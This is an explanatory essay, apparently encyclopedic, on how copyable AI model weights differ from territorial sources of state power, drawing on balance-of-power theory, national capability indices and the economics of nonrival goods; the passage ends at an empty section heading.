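# Copyable AI Capability and Territorial State Power

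## AI models, states and the balance between them

Copyable AI capability is the part of a country's strength in artificial intelligence (AI) that a second holder can obtain in full while the first holder keeps it. The clearest example is a trained AI model, which is a computer file. Territorial state power comes from people, land, industry and institutions, which a rival can acquire only slowly or by conquest. Scholars of international relations have long studied how states restrain one another when their strength comes from territory and population. AI models complicate that analysis because a state without a leading model can gain one within a day if someone steals, sells or publishes it.

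### How developers train and run a model

The leading AI systems use neural networks, which are programs with many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the network produces nonsense. During training, developers feed the network an example, such as a passage of text without its next word. An algorithm measures how far the network's output was from the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the next output will be a little closer. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can translate or produce working software using what training has stored in the weights, although no programmer has written rules for these tasks.

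The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the adjusting procedure on all of it, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a general "base model". In post-training, they train the base model further on chosen examples, reward good answers, penalise bad ones, and test it until it meets their specifications. Finally, engineers add other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content and tools for searching the web. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

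Running a trained model is called inference. When someone types a question, the chips turn the words into numbers, combine those with the weights and turn the result back into words. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the same file can serve one user or run as thousands of copies at once if there are enough chips. A single copy needs only a small fraction of the chips that trained it, but newer models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, and each step takes more computation.

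### Weights, algorithmic knowledge and compute

Anyone who wants a leading model needs either its weights or the means to produce weights of similar quality. The weights are by far the easier of the two to move. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, the largest models whose makers still disclose their size have had about a trillion weights for three years. At two bytes per weight, such a model is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit internet connection in under five hours. The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models, which may well be larger, but a file five times the size would still take only about a day to send.

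Algorithmic knowledge is what developers know about designing and training models, such as which network architectures work, how to filter and mix data, which settings keep a long training run from failing, and what colleagues have already tried without success. Some of it exists as code and internal documents, and some only in engineers' heads. Companies guard it closely. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI examined, developers released 80 without training code and only 4 with open-source training code. Someone who obtains a copied weights file gets the results of this knowledge, but not instructions for producing the next model.

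Compute is the specialised chips that train and run models, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. It is heavy and expensive, and it stays where its owners built it. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state at peak demand, and notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A state that acquires a model's weights file still needs compute to run the model, and far more to train a successor.

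### Frontier models and open-weight models

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability existing at the time, so it can lose that status without changing. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the benchmarking platform Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. A stolen model would likewise stop being a frontier model once its original developers released something stronger, unless the thief could improve on the copy.

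Developers differ in how much access they give to their models. Most commonly, they keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Stanford HAI counted 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in this group. Customers never hold the weights, and the company can end the service at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone may download and run the weights, sometimes under licence conditions. Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights cannot be recalled after release, that users can remove the built-in safeguards more easily, and that nobody monitors what users do with the model on their own machines.

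A government that uses a foreign model through an API in peacetime can lose access to it in a crisis. If the government has the model file and enough chips to run it, it can keep using the model whatever the developer or the developer's government decides.

### Balance of power and mutual checking

"Power" can mean a state's ability to make other states do what it wants, or the resources that give it that ability, mainly economic and military ones. Here it means the resources. A balance of power exists when no state has enough of them to dominate the rest. Scholars call an international system unipolar when it has one centre of power (as with the United States after the Cold War), bipolar when it has two, and multipolar when it has three or more. A multipolar system is balanced when no state has more power than all the others combined.

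Suppose state A has 40 units of power, B has 35 and C has 25. Although the three are far from equal, any two together outweigh the third. Even the two weakest, B and C, have 60 units against A's 40.

Suppose A's leaders consider attacking C. B's leaders may not like C, but if A conquered C and absorbed its resources, A would have 65 units to B's 35 and could attack B next. B therefore has a strong reason to join C, and together they are stronger than A. A's leaders can foresee this, so they leave C alone. This is mutual checking, in which each power restrains itself because the others could punish it for overreaching.

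The arithmetic leaves out a lot. Real power does not come in units, and leaders often misjudge how much of it a rival has. B might side with A in the hope of a share of the spoils, which scholars call bandwagoning. Even if B is willing to oppose A, it needs time to notice the threat, reach an agreement with C and move its forces. Besides forming alliances, states can meet a threat by building up their own strength. With territorial resources that takes years, because a government has to train soldiers and build factories.

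In the example, only a large shift in power would end the checking. If B and C stand still, A must gain more than 20 units, half of what it already has, to outweigh them together. Population growth and new industry might add that much over a generation, but B and C would see it coming and have the same time to respond.

### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies in the United States make the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has found that American developers made every model at the frontier since 2023. The main Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, follow some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores in early December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that Claude Fable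 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, had reached about three months before. Other countries hardly appear at the top. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count gives minor and major releases equal weight, so it measures activity better than strength, but its ranking agrees with the other evidence.

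Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar. The distribution of armies, populations and economies can still be multipolar when two countries hold nearly all the leading models. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in judging how AI affects the balance of power.

The states ranked below the United States and China, which analysts call middle powers, depend largely on those two countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) states that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve some technological agency. Several governments have tried to reduce their dependence by buying "sovereign AI", meaning AI infrastructure under national control. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports Stanford researchers' view that the packages sold by Nvidia, Microsoft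 and OpenAI give a country more say over where its systems are located and whose courts have jurisdiction, but no control over the underlying technology.

The dependence is plain in late 2026, but analysts disagree about how long it will last. Chatham House researchers expect that rising defence budgets and a wish for independence may produce a more multipolar AI industry. Their case is stronger for military applications and the spread of good-enough AI through an economy than for frontier models, and they call their own projections speculative. Segal considers the opposite outcome, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems and the middle powers never catch up.

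### The company's file and the nation's capability

A company usually holds the weights of an "American" or "Chinese" AI model, so the national label does not imply government ownership as it does for the American navy. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, and academic institutions alone produced one. Funding is also mostly private. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

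A government that wants to use such a model, or to keep it from others, has to work through law and contract. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It later lifted the order. The US government could therefore control foreign access to models it did not own.

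A contract with an AI company can give a state less control than a contract with a missile manufacturer, which does not normally dispute what a defence ministry may target. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Segal reads as an apparent punishment. At the time, US forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran.

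In China, the Communist Party has firmer control over companies. Segal describes a long-running plan of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. Segal has little doubt that the party is in command, even where the interests of firms and the state diverge. But that control matters less once a company has given its product away. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so anyone with suitable chips, including an American agency, can now run the same model as a Chinese agency. To that extent, the model is no longer a Chinese advantage, although the engineers who made it still work in Beijing.

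National AI capability thus depends partly on whom a state can command and partly on who has the file that contains a model. A state can obtain that file without any change in territory, population or law. Suppose that C, the weakest of the three states in the example, obtains the best model that A's companies have. C's 25 units of power, like its neighbours' 40 and 35, rest on resources that took decades to build, but C might be able to copy the model in hours. Whether the balance still holds depends on whether the copy adds two units to C's power or thirty, and on whether A and B have time to react before C can use it.

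## Why state power cannot be moved quickly

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which gave balance-of-power theory its modern form, Kenneth Waltz wrote that a state's rank depends on the size of its population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He held that a state needs all of these to reach the top rank. Most are rooted resources, meaning sources of power tied to a place and its people, which nobody can move or duplicate quickly. In the example of the three states, C's 25 units are rooted resources.

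To gain a rooted resource, a rival must either take it from its owner or spend years building an equivalent. Someone who copies a model file leaves the owner's copy in place and doesn't have to build their own model. Whether population, land and institutions are rooted depends on how fast a rival could seize them or build equivalents.

### People, land and institutions

A government that wants more twenty-year-old workers has to wait twenty years for them, unless it attracts immigrants. Immigration is quicker, and a few specialists can make a large difference, as the physicists who fled Europe in the 1930s did to the American atomic bomb project. But a person who moves to one country has left another. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for a data set on national power, notes that total population changes very slowly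 and that anything able to change it radically will usually be well documented.

Land cannot move, but its ownership can change in a day. The United States bought Alaska from Russia by treaty in 1867. Such a purchase requires a willing seller, who gives up what the buyer gains. If no one is willing to sell, a state needs an army to take the land.

Institutions take time to build, even when a state copies their rules from abroad. Rulers have often imitated foreign states. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, cites Peter the Great, who rebuilt Russia on Dutch precepts. Anyone can copy a constitution or a tax code in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to train officials, compile registers of property and income, and get people to obey. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began disarming the great nobles in the 1620s and declared that only the king could keep armed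 forces. Although Richelieu was already running the government, the doctrine took another half-century to become effective.

### Reach and consent

In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without negotiating with anyone. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. An ancient emperor could have anyone nearby executed but had trouble reaching subjects farther away. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot execute people at will, but their officials can tax incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

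Part of Mann's account suggests that infrastructural power should be easy to copy. It grew out of techniques such as a division of labour among officials, writing, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communications. None of these belongs to the state by nature, and rulers could not keep them to themselves. In Mesopotamia, scribes at temple storehouses developed writing to record who owned what and who owed what to the community, and for a long time only officials used it. When alphabets and parchment became common around 1000 BC, traders, village priests and small trading peoples such as the Phoenicians took the lead, and their power came to rival that of the empires.

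These groups had learned the technique but had not acquired the state's position. Mann argues that only a state has a centre whose authority covers a whole territory and stops at its border. In Mann's example, General Motors rules the assembly of cars but not the land around Detroit. An AI model is a technique in this sense. A finance ministry with a better model could check tax returns more effectively, but only if people already filed them. *State Infrastructural Power: Approaches to Conceptualization and Measurement* distinguishes the capabilities of the central state from its reach across the territory. A stolen model would add to the central capabilities first, and would change little in a province where the government has no registers and few officials.

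Tilly's essay helps to explain why a state's reach depends on consent. In Tilly's simplified history of Europe, a lord who wanted to fight wars needed men, food and money from the people under his control, so he set up tax offices, courts and police to collect them. Where people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. These concessions limited later rulers but did not make the state poor. The wars against Napoleon raised Britain's tax take from 15 to 24 percent of national income, almost three times the French level. Mann sees something similar in the Second World War, when democratic Britain mobilised its society further than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. A thief cannot steal people's willingness to pay taxes and serve, and a conqueror has to replace it with force.

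States have sometimes acquired military power without this consent. During the twentieth century, states increasingly lent, gave or sold one another the means of war. Many former colonies got their armies from outside, without long bargaining between rulers and ruled, and those armies then overshadowed every other organisation in the country. Weapons and training could therefore move between states well before AI, without the restraints that European taxpayers and conscripts had imposed on their rulers. Tilly admits that the essay offers few illustrations and hardly any evidence, and it deals mainly with Western Europe, so it is more useful for explaining how such restraints can arise than for proving that they always do.

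### Six shares of world totals

Researchers who compare states over long periods need numbers. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), available for the years 1816 to 2022 in the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. It is the average of six shares:

CINC = (TP + UP + IS + EC + ME + MP) ÷ 6

The letters stand for total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel. Each is the state's share of the total for all states in that year. In the codebook's worked example, a state has shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076. These add up to 0.186, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.031, or about 3 percent of the world's capabilities.

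In 2007, China scored 0.199 on the index and the United States scored 0.142. The highest score on record is the United States' in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the documentation of a software tool for research on war. Because the index uses shares, a state's score rises when other states lose capability. In 1945, American industry was intact, while much of Germany's and Japan's was in ruins.

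Now let agents of C copy A's best model on a Tuesday night.

| Component | What the researchers count | What would have to happen in C before it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | Everyone in the state | Births, deaths or migration on a large scale |
| Urban population | Residents of large cities | Many people move to the cities |
| Iron and steel | Tons produced in the year | Steelworks produce more |
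| Energy | Consumption, converted into tons of coal | Factories or data centres use more power |
| Military expenditure | Spending in current US dollars | The government spends more on its forces |
| Military personnel | Troops ready for combat on 1 January | The army recruits more soldiers |

Neither C's score nor A's changes between Tuesday and Wednesday. Even if C later came to run every AI data centre in the world, at the 29.6 gigawatts Stanford HAI estimates, this would directly raise its share of world energy use by less than half a percentage point and its overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

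A sceptic can reply that this reflects the index more than it reflects power. None of the six components measures knowledge. The Correlates of War Project also left out political institutions and the competence of officials, because it considered them influences on how efficiently a state uses its material capabilities, not capabilities themselves. Its researchers were not trying to build the best predictor of success in war. Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), objects that such totals ignore what it costs to feed, police and protect a large population. On the index, Russia in the 1990s scored higher than Germany, France and Britain combined. Beckley prefers to multiply a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per head.

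The sceptic is right about the index, but Beckley's measure would not change on Wednesday either, because C's firms would first have to start using the model. They would also need chips and data centres, which are rooted resources too. The most likely exceptions to this delay are uses that need few people and little industry, such as searching A's computer networks for weaknesses. Measures built from annual national statistics would not register those uses in time.

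### Madison's army and militia

In 1788 Americans were debating a related question within their own country, whether a federal government with a professional army could overpower the thirteen states. James Madison tried to settle it with arithmetic in *The Federalist 46*. He estimated that a country can keep at most one in a hundred of its people in a standing army, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms. For the United States that meant no more than 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, led by officers chosen from among themselves. The militia would outnumber the army by roughly 17 or 20 to one.

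Madison's proportions imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million, of whom 625,000 to 750,000 could fight. A militia of half a million would be two-thirds to four-fifths of those men, so Madison assumed that most of the country's fighting men would turn out on the same side. He expected an attack on the states' authority to alarm all of them, and their governments to correspond and plan a common resistance, as they had against Britain, which is a small-scale form of mutual checking. He also thought it absurd that the people would watch a hostile army grow for years and go on paying for it.

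Madison's calculation assumes that force grows with the number of willing people. On that assumption, the army is limited because a society can spare only so many workers to be soldiers, while the militia is strong. This was doubtful even at the time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 25* that only a regular army could reliably fight another. If training made one federal soldier worth twenty militiamen, the militia would lose the advantage Madison gave it.

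How much better the soldiers would have to be depends on how they fight. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War that an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers when every fighter can aim at any enemy. By that rule, each federal soldier would have to be about 280 to 400 times as effective as a militiaman. But the rule assumes the whole militia is present at once, and an army can attack scattered companies one at a time.

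A modern commentary on the essay, also titled *Federalist No. 46*, finds that for about a century and a half Madison was right that Americans would not accept a large permanent military establishment. It also describes a weakness he had not anticipated: Congress could move the states by withholding money, without having to outnumber anyone. Southern states ended their formal resistance to school desegregation when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education money to segregated schools.

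If force grows with machines instead of people, a government with armed drones and software to fly them is no longer limited to one soldier per hundred inhabitants. The size of its force depends on money, factories and electricity, and half a million citizens with rifles may be no match for it. Some of Madison's conclusion still holds, because people have to build, supply and repair the machines and can refuse, although this protection weakens as more of that work is automated. The states could also buy their own drones. Several armed governments would then check one another, and the number of citizens behind each would matter much less.

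Such a check would work only if the governments noticed when one of them was pulling ahead. Madison counted on years of warning. Building a drone factory gives about as much warning as building a barracks, but a government could install better software in drones it already had, and its neighbours might not notice.

### Conquest, collapse and mobile capital

Territorial power has sometimes changed hands quickly. In May and June 1940, Germany took control of the industry of France, Belgium and the Netherlands in about six weeks. Political thinkers have long argued that such a conquest is worthless because a modern workforce will resist and skilled work is hard to compel. Peter Liberman tested this claim in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) against cases including the German occupation of western Europe, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's empire in East Asia and Soviet rule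 over Eastern Europe.

Liberman found that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal. Rich societies produce far more than they need to survive, and an occupier can use their railways, records and police much as the previous government did. So infrastructural power, in Mann's sense, can pass to a conqueror along with territory. This is the best evidence against the idea that a state's institutions cannot be stolen. Still, Nazi Germany had to defeat several armies before it could take anything, and by the end of 1941 it was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. It had lost all its conquests by May 1945.

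Stephen Brooks, in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), argued that conquerors would now gain less than they once did. Companies have spread production over many countries, so an invader captures only some of the stages. Economies that depend on innovation also need foreign investment and a free exchange of ideas, which an occupation tends to discourage. Brooks and Liberman disagree less than it seems, because Liberman's evidence comes largely from coal, steel and factory economies.

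Large shifts in rooted power are not always slow. The Soviet Union lost its rooted power without an invasion, and its collapse ended the bipolar balance with the United States within months. Between the failed coup of August 1991 and the end of December, the government in Moscow lost fourteen of its fifteen republics. Russia kept about three-quarters of the land but only about half of the 290 million people. According to *The Soviet Experiment with Empire* (2025), the Soviet share of world energy use had fallen back to half its peak by 1992, and industry in the former Soviet-bloc states declined steeply during the 1990s.

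But the power that Moscow lost was divided among new states, and some of it disappeared with the factories that closed. No rival acquired it, and a rival would have had to govern those republics to use it. Most foreign governments failed to predict the collapse, but they could watch it happen and had time to respond. Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990, and *Russia as a great power from 1815 to the present day* treats the decline in Soviet economic growth as a long-run process. The nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were easier to move than the population or the steelworks, but moving them to Russia still took until late 1996.

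Richard Rosecrance's objection goes further, since it implies that territory had already lost its importance. In *The Rise of the Virtual State* (1996), Rosecrance argued that states once fought over land because land produced most of their wealth. In advanced economies, capital, skilled labour and information now produce more wealth than land does, and all three can cross borders. A "virtual state", of which Hong Kong was the leading example, keeps design, finance and marketing at home and has much of its manufacturing done abroad. It has little reason to conquer its neighbours, since their capital and skilled workers would move abroad before its army arrived.

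States have long been able to become powerful with little land. Tilly points out that the greatest powers until the eighteenth century were maritime states, such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, which had a great deal of trade and credit. But their ports and naval bases stayed where they were. Mobile capital also depends on whoever controls the territory where it is held. Britain handed Hong Kong over to China in 1997, and the city had no army to resist with. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine in a war for territory, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held in Europe.

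Rosecrance's argument is strongest for knowledge, which one country can gain without another losing it. When money or a factory moves abroad, the home country loses it, and both governments can count the jobs that move with a factory. The evidence suggests that control over people, land and institutions can shift suddenly, but the shift is usually visible and someone usually suffers great losses. When France fell in June 1940, the British government knew within days what Germany had gained and could see which ports an invasion would come from.

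## Which parts of AI capability can be copied

If C's army takes one of A's provinces, A no longer has the province, but if C's agents copy A's best AI model, A still has the model. Economists explain this difference with two terms, rivalry and excludability. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) uses them to explain how new technology makes economies grow. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents someone else from using it, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it.

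Most ordinary goods are rival and excludable. A space in a shopping centre's car park is rival, because two cars cannot use it at once, but it is hardly excludable, because guarding it would cost more than it is worth. Published scientific research is neither rival nor excludable. A computer program's code is nonrival, but its owner can make it excludable through copyright law or encryption.

Model weights, like program code, are files that can be copied. Copyright gives little protection between states, because State A's courts cannot enforce a judgment against State C's intelligence service, so a company has to keep the file secure. That work is unfinished. The industry and government experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) put deterring the theft or sabotage of AI assets first on their list. A company that publishes its weights permanently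 gives up the ability to exclude others from using them.

### What the owner loses

In the example of the three states, suppose C conquers one of A's provinces, worth 5 units. A falls from 40 to 35 and C rises from 25 to 30, so A's lead over C shrinks from 15 units to 5. B still has 35 percent of the total.

Suppose instead that C copies a model that adds 5 units to its power. C again rises to 30, but A keeps its 40, so A's lead over C shrinks only to 10. The total grows to 105 units, so A's share falls from 40 to 38 percent and B's from 35 to 33 percent, even though nobody broke into B's computers. B therefore has good reason to worry about the security of A's companies, but it is even less likely than A to notice a theft.

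A may also lose in absolute terms, because some of the advantages of having the model depend on being its only holder, even though the file itself is nonrival. The company that made the model loses sales if C offers the copy cheaply. If A's armed forces use the same model, C's engineers can study their copy to find inputs that make it fail. If A was using the model to find weaknesses in C's software, C can now use its copy to find and repair them first.

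When a spy copies a company's AI model, the original stays in place. Unlike an invaded country, the company learns of the theft only if its monitoring detects the intruder or the copy turns up somewhere. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a security researcher at the think tank RAND, says the spies behind one large hacking campaign had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets, which included several US government departments.

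### Seven parts of AI capability

A country's AI capability consists of more than models. The table gives rough estimates for seven parts of it.

| Part | Can a rival copy it? | How fast? | Can the owner undo the transfer? | Would the owner know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, completely | Hours to days | No | Only if monitoring catches it |
| Algorithmic knowledge | The written part; people have to teach the rest | Hours for documents, months or years for skills | No | Often not |
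| Training data | Yes, and much of it is public | Hours to weeks | No | Often not |
| Staff | No, but they can move and teach others | Months to hire, years to train | Partly, by hiring them back | It would know who left, but not what they passed on |
| Compute | No, but chips can change hands | Months to buy or smuggle, years to build | Sometimes, by seizing chips or refusing repairs | It would miss stolen chips, but may not know about resold ones |
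| Electricity | No | Years to build power stations | A supplier can stop exports | Yes |
| Organisations that use the model | Only what they have written down | Hours for records, years for a working organisation | Not for records | Often not for records |

The owner of an AI capability is least likely to notice the transfer of the parts a rival can copy, because nothing goes missing. The owner also cannot get those parts back. A government can recover a shipment of chips, but it can never be sure it has found every copy of a file.

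Algorithmic knowledge is harder to guard than weights, although much of it is harder to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that a model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the company. Many employees need to know it, including the researchers improving it and the engineers making it run efficiently. By contrast, nobody can memorise trillions of weights, and most employees can use a model without access to the full weights file. A later RAND report on protecting algorithmic knowledge adds that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people, whereas a company can keep weights in one place.

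Training data is less exclusive. Developers collect much of it from public websites or buy it from companies that will sell it to others too. The exceptions are what a developer makes or commissions for itself, such as worked solutions by specialists and records of how customers use its products.

Staff are rival, which Romer illustrates with the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person takes as much effort as teaching the first. But an engineer who moves from A to C can explain A's methods to a hundred new colleagues. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, describes Chinese efforts to attract AI researchers through recruitment programmes and to pressure others into returning.

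Chips are also rival, because a chip doing A's work cannot do C's at the same time. According to Lohn, Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of AI chips past American export controls. Each smuggled chip could have gone to another customer, and the smugglers had to obtain thousands of them. Electricity can cross a border by cable, but the exporting country can cut off the supply.

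Romer's example of a disk-drive manufacturer shows how the copyable and rooted parts work together. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time on a design. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If D is the design, X is all the rival inputs and F is the output they produce together, then:

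F(D, 2X) = 2 × F(D, X)

Someone who steals an AI model's weights file gets all of the weights but none of the other resources needed to run the model, mainly chips and electricity. If the owner has ten times as many suitable chips as the thief, the owner can still get about ten times as much work out of the same model after the theft, at least on work that divides into separate tasks.

### Copying Kimi K3

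Moonshot's Kimi K3 makes a good worked example because anyone can inspect the file. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which is developers' usual word for a model's learned numbers. It was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it in July 2026, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* If each parameter takes up one byte, or eight bits, the file is 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second:

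2.8 trillion bytes × 8 = 22.4 trillion bits

22.4 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 22,400 seconds, or about 6.2 hours

The real file is smaller because Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to transfer. The size of Anthropic's Mythos is secret, but Scaling01 repeats a rumour that it has 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would take about 22 hours.

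Producing such a file takes about 350 times as long as the 6.2-hour transfer if pre-training lasts 90 days, and the developers also need months of experiments beforehand and post-training afterwards. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Nevo points out that such figures leave out much of the spending on talented staff and infrastructure. An intrusion may be expensive, but its cost does not rise with the cost of training, so a model that cost ten times as much to train is a better target and may be no harder to copy.

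The size of the file gives its owner some protection. RAND observes that companies can watch for transfers of several terabytes more easily than for small ones. But if intruders can go unnoticed for a year, they have time to move the file slowly.

### What a blueprint leaves out

Someone who steals a machine's blueprint still has to build the machine. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines how much a blueprint leaves out when the machine is an atomic bomb. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Its everyday example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride could not explain how, and parents do not teach it from a list of instructions.

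The physicists who started the American bomb project thought that explicit knowledge would be nearly enough to build a bomb. According to a version of the essay in MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, drawn up in 1942, had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was sound, but building it raised many engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

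MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had elaborate computer simulations, but they considered a simulation good if it came within 25 percent of a bomb's actual explosive power, and they used judgment to decide which results to trust. A new designer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a secret textbook but gave up. In the factories, workers had to judge by eye when a metal surface was clean enough for the next layer, and no instrument the laboratories tried did this as well.

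Many of the designers who gave this evidence wanted to keep testing bombs, and the more their work depended on experience, the stronger their case for tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this but note that the few designers who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point to the Soviet Union and Britain, which both set out to copy an American bomb and took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, since both countries also had to produce the plutonium.

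The essay's main conclusion is that if nobody designed a nuclear weapon for two generations, the tacit knowledge might be lost when the last designers died, and their successors would partly have to reinvent the bomb from the documents. A state that steals documents faces the same difficulty, except that the people with the missing knowledge are alive and work for its rival.

### Skills in the weights

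A weights file is a working product, like a finished bomb rather than a drawing of one, so a thief does not have to build anything from a plan. Unlike a bomb, it can be stolen without depriving its owner of it, and the thief can make as many further copies as there are chips to run them. Nevo says that the thief still needs to understand machine learning and may not be able to work out the whole architecture from the weights, but considers these obstacles small compared with training the model.

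The weights also contain much of what a blueprint leaves out. Neural networks learn from examples of good work instead of written rules, so they now routinely perform skills that people cannot explain. MacKenzie's book calls this tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines, which was a reasonable view in the 1990s, when many programmers were still trying to write down experts' rules one by one. *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge* (Fenstermacher 2005) objected that a computer may still be able to perform a skill that people cannot explain, if it represents the skill in some other way.

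In Romer's terms, training a model turns skill from a rival good into a nonrival one. An experienced programmer's judgment used to exist only in that programmer's head, so a firm that wanted twice as much had to find a second programmer. Once a model has learned to do the same work, the skill is part of a file that can be copied.

Such a file includes some of the skills of AI developers. In scaling01's assessment, Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were both at the frontier in July 2026 at writing the specialised code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Few engineers do that work well, and developers need it to test new ideas cheaply. PostTrainBench measures how well one model can post-train another, and Moonshot reports scores of 36.6 for Kimi K3 and 41.4 for Claude Fable 5. A state that copied such a model would get some help building the next one.

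Even so, someone who has the weights learns little about how the developers produced them. Kimi K3 is a useful example because outsiders have studied it closely. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) took the model's architecture from the configuration file that Moonshot released with the weights. The model has 93 layers, 24 of which use a method of relating distant parts of a text that needs more computation. It also contains 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time.

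Outsiders know about the training from a separate technical report. A set of notes on that report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describes how Moonshot lengthened the training texts in four stages, from 8,000 to a million tokens (word fragments), and trained nine specialised models and combined their abilities in one. None of this, nor the experiments that failed, can be seen in the 2.8 trillion numbers that make up the model. Someone who stole an unpublished model would have no such report unless they stole that too.

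How much this matters depends on how often C can steal. With the weights alone, its engineers can train the copy further for their own purposes or use its answers to train other models. But they cannot easily produce the next generation of models, and the copy becomes outdated. For this reason, *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the theft of GPT-4 would matter little, but that the methods then under development were already worth protecting. After a single theft, C would probably gain more in the long run from A's methods than from A's current model. But if C's agents can keep taking each new model from A's networks as it appears, C can do without the methods for as long as that access lasts.

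### Know-how that firms write down

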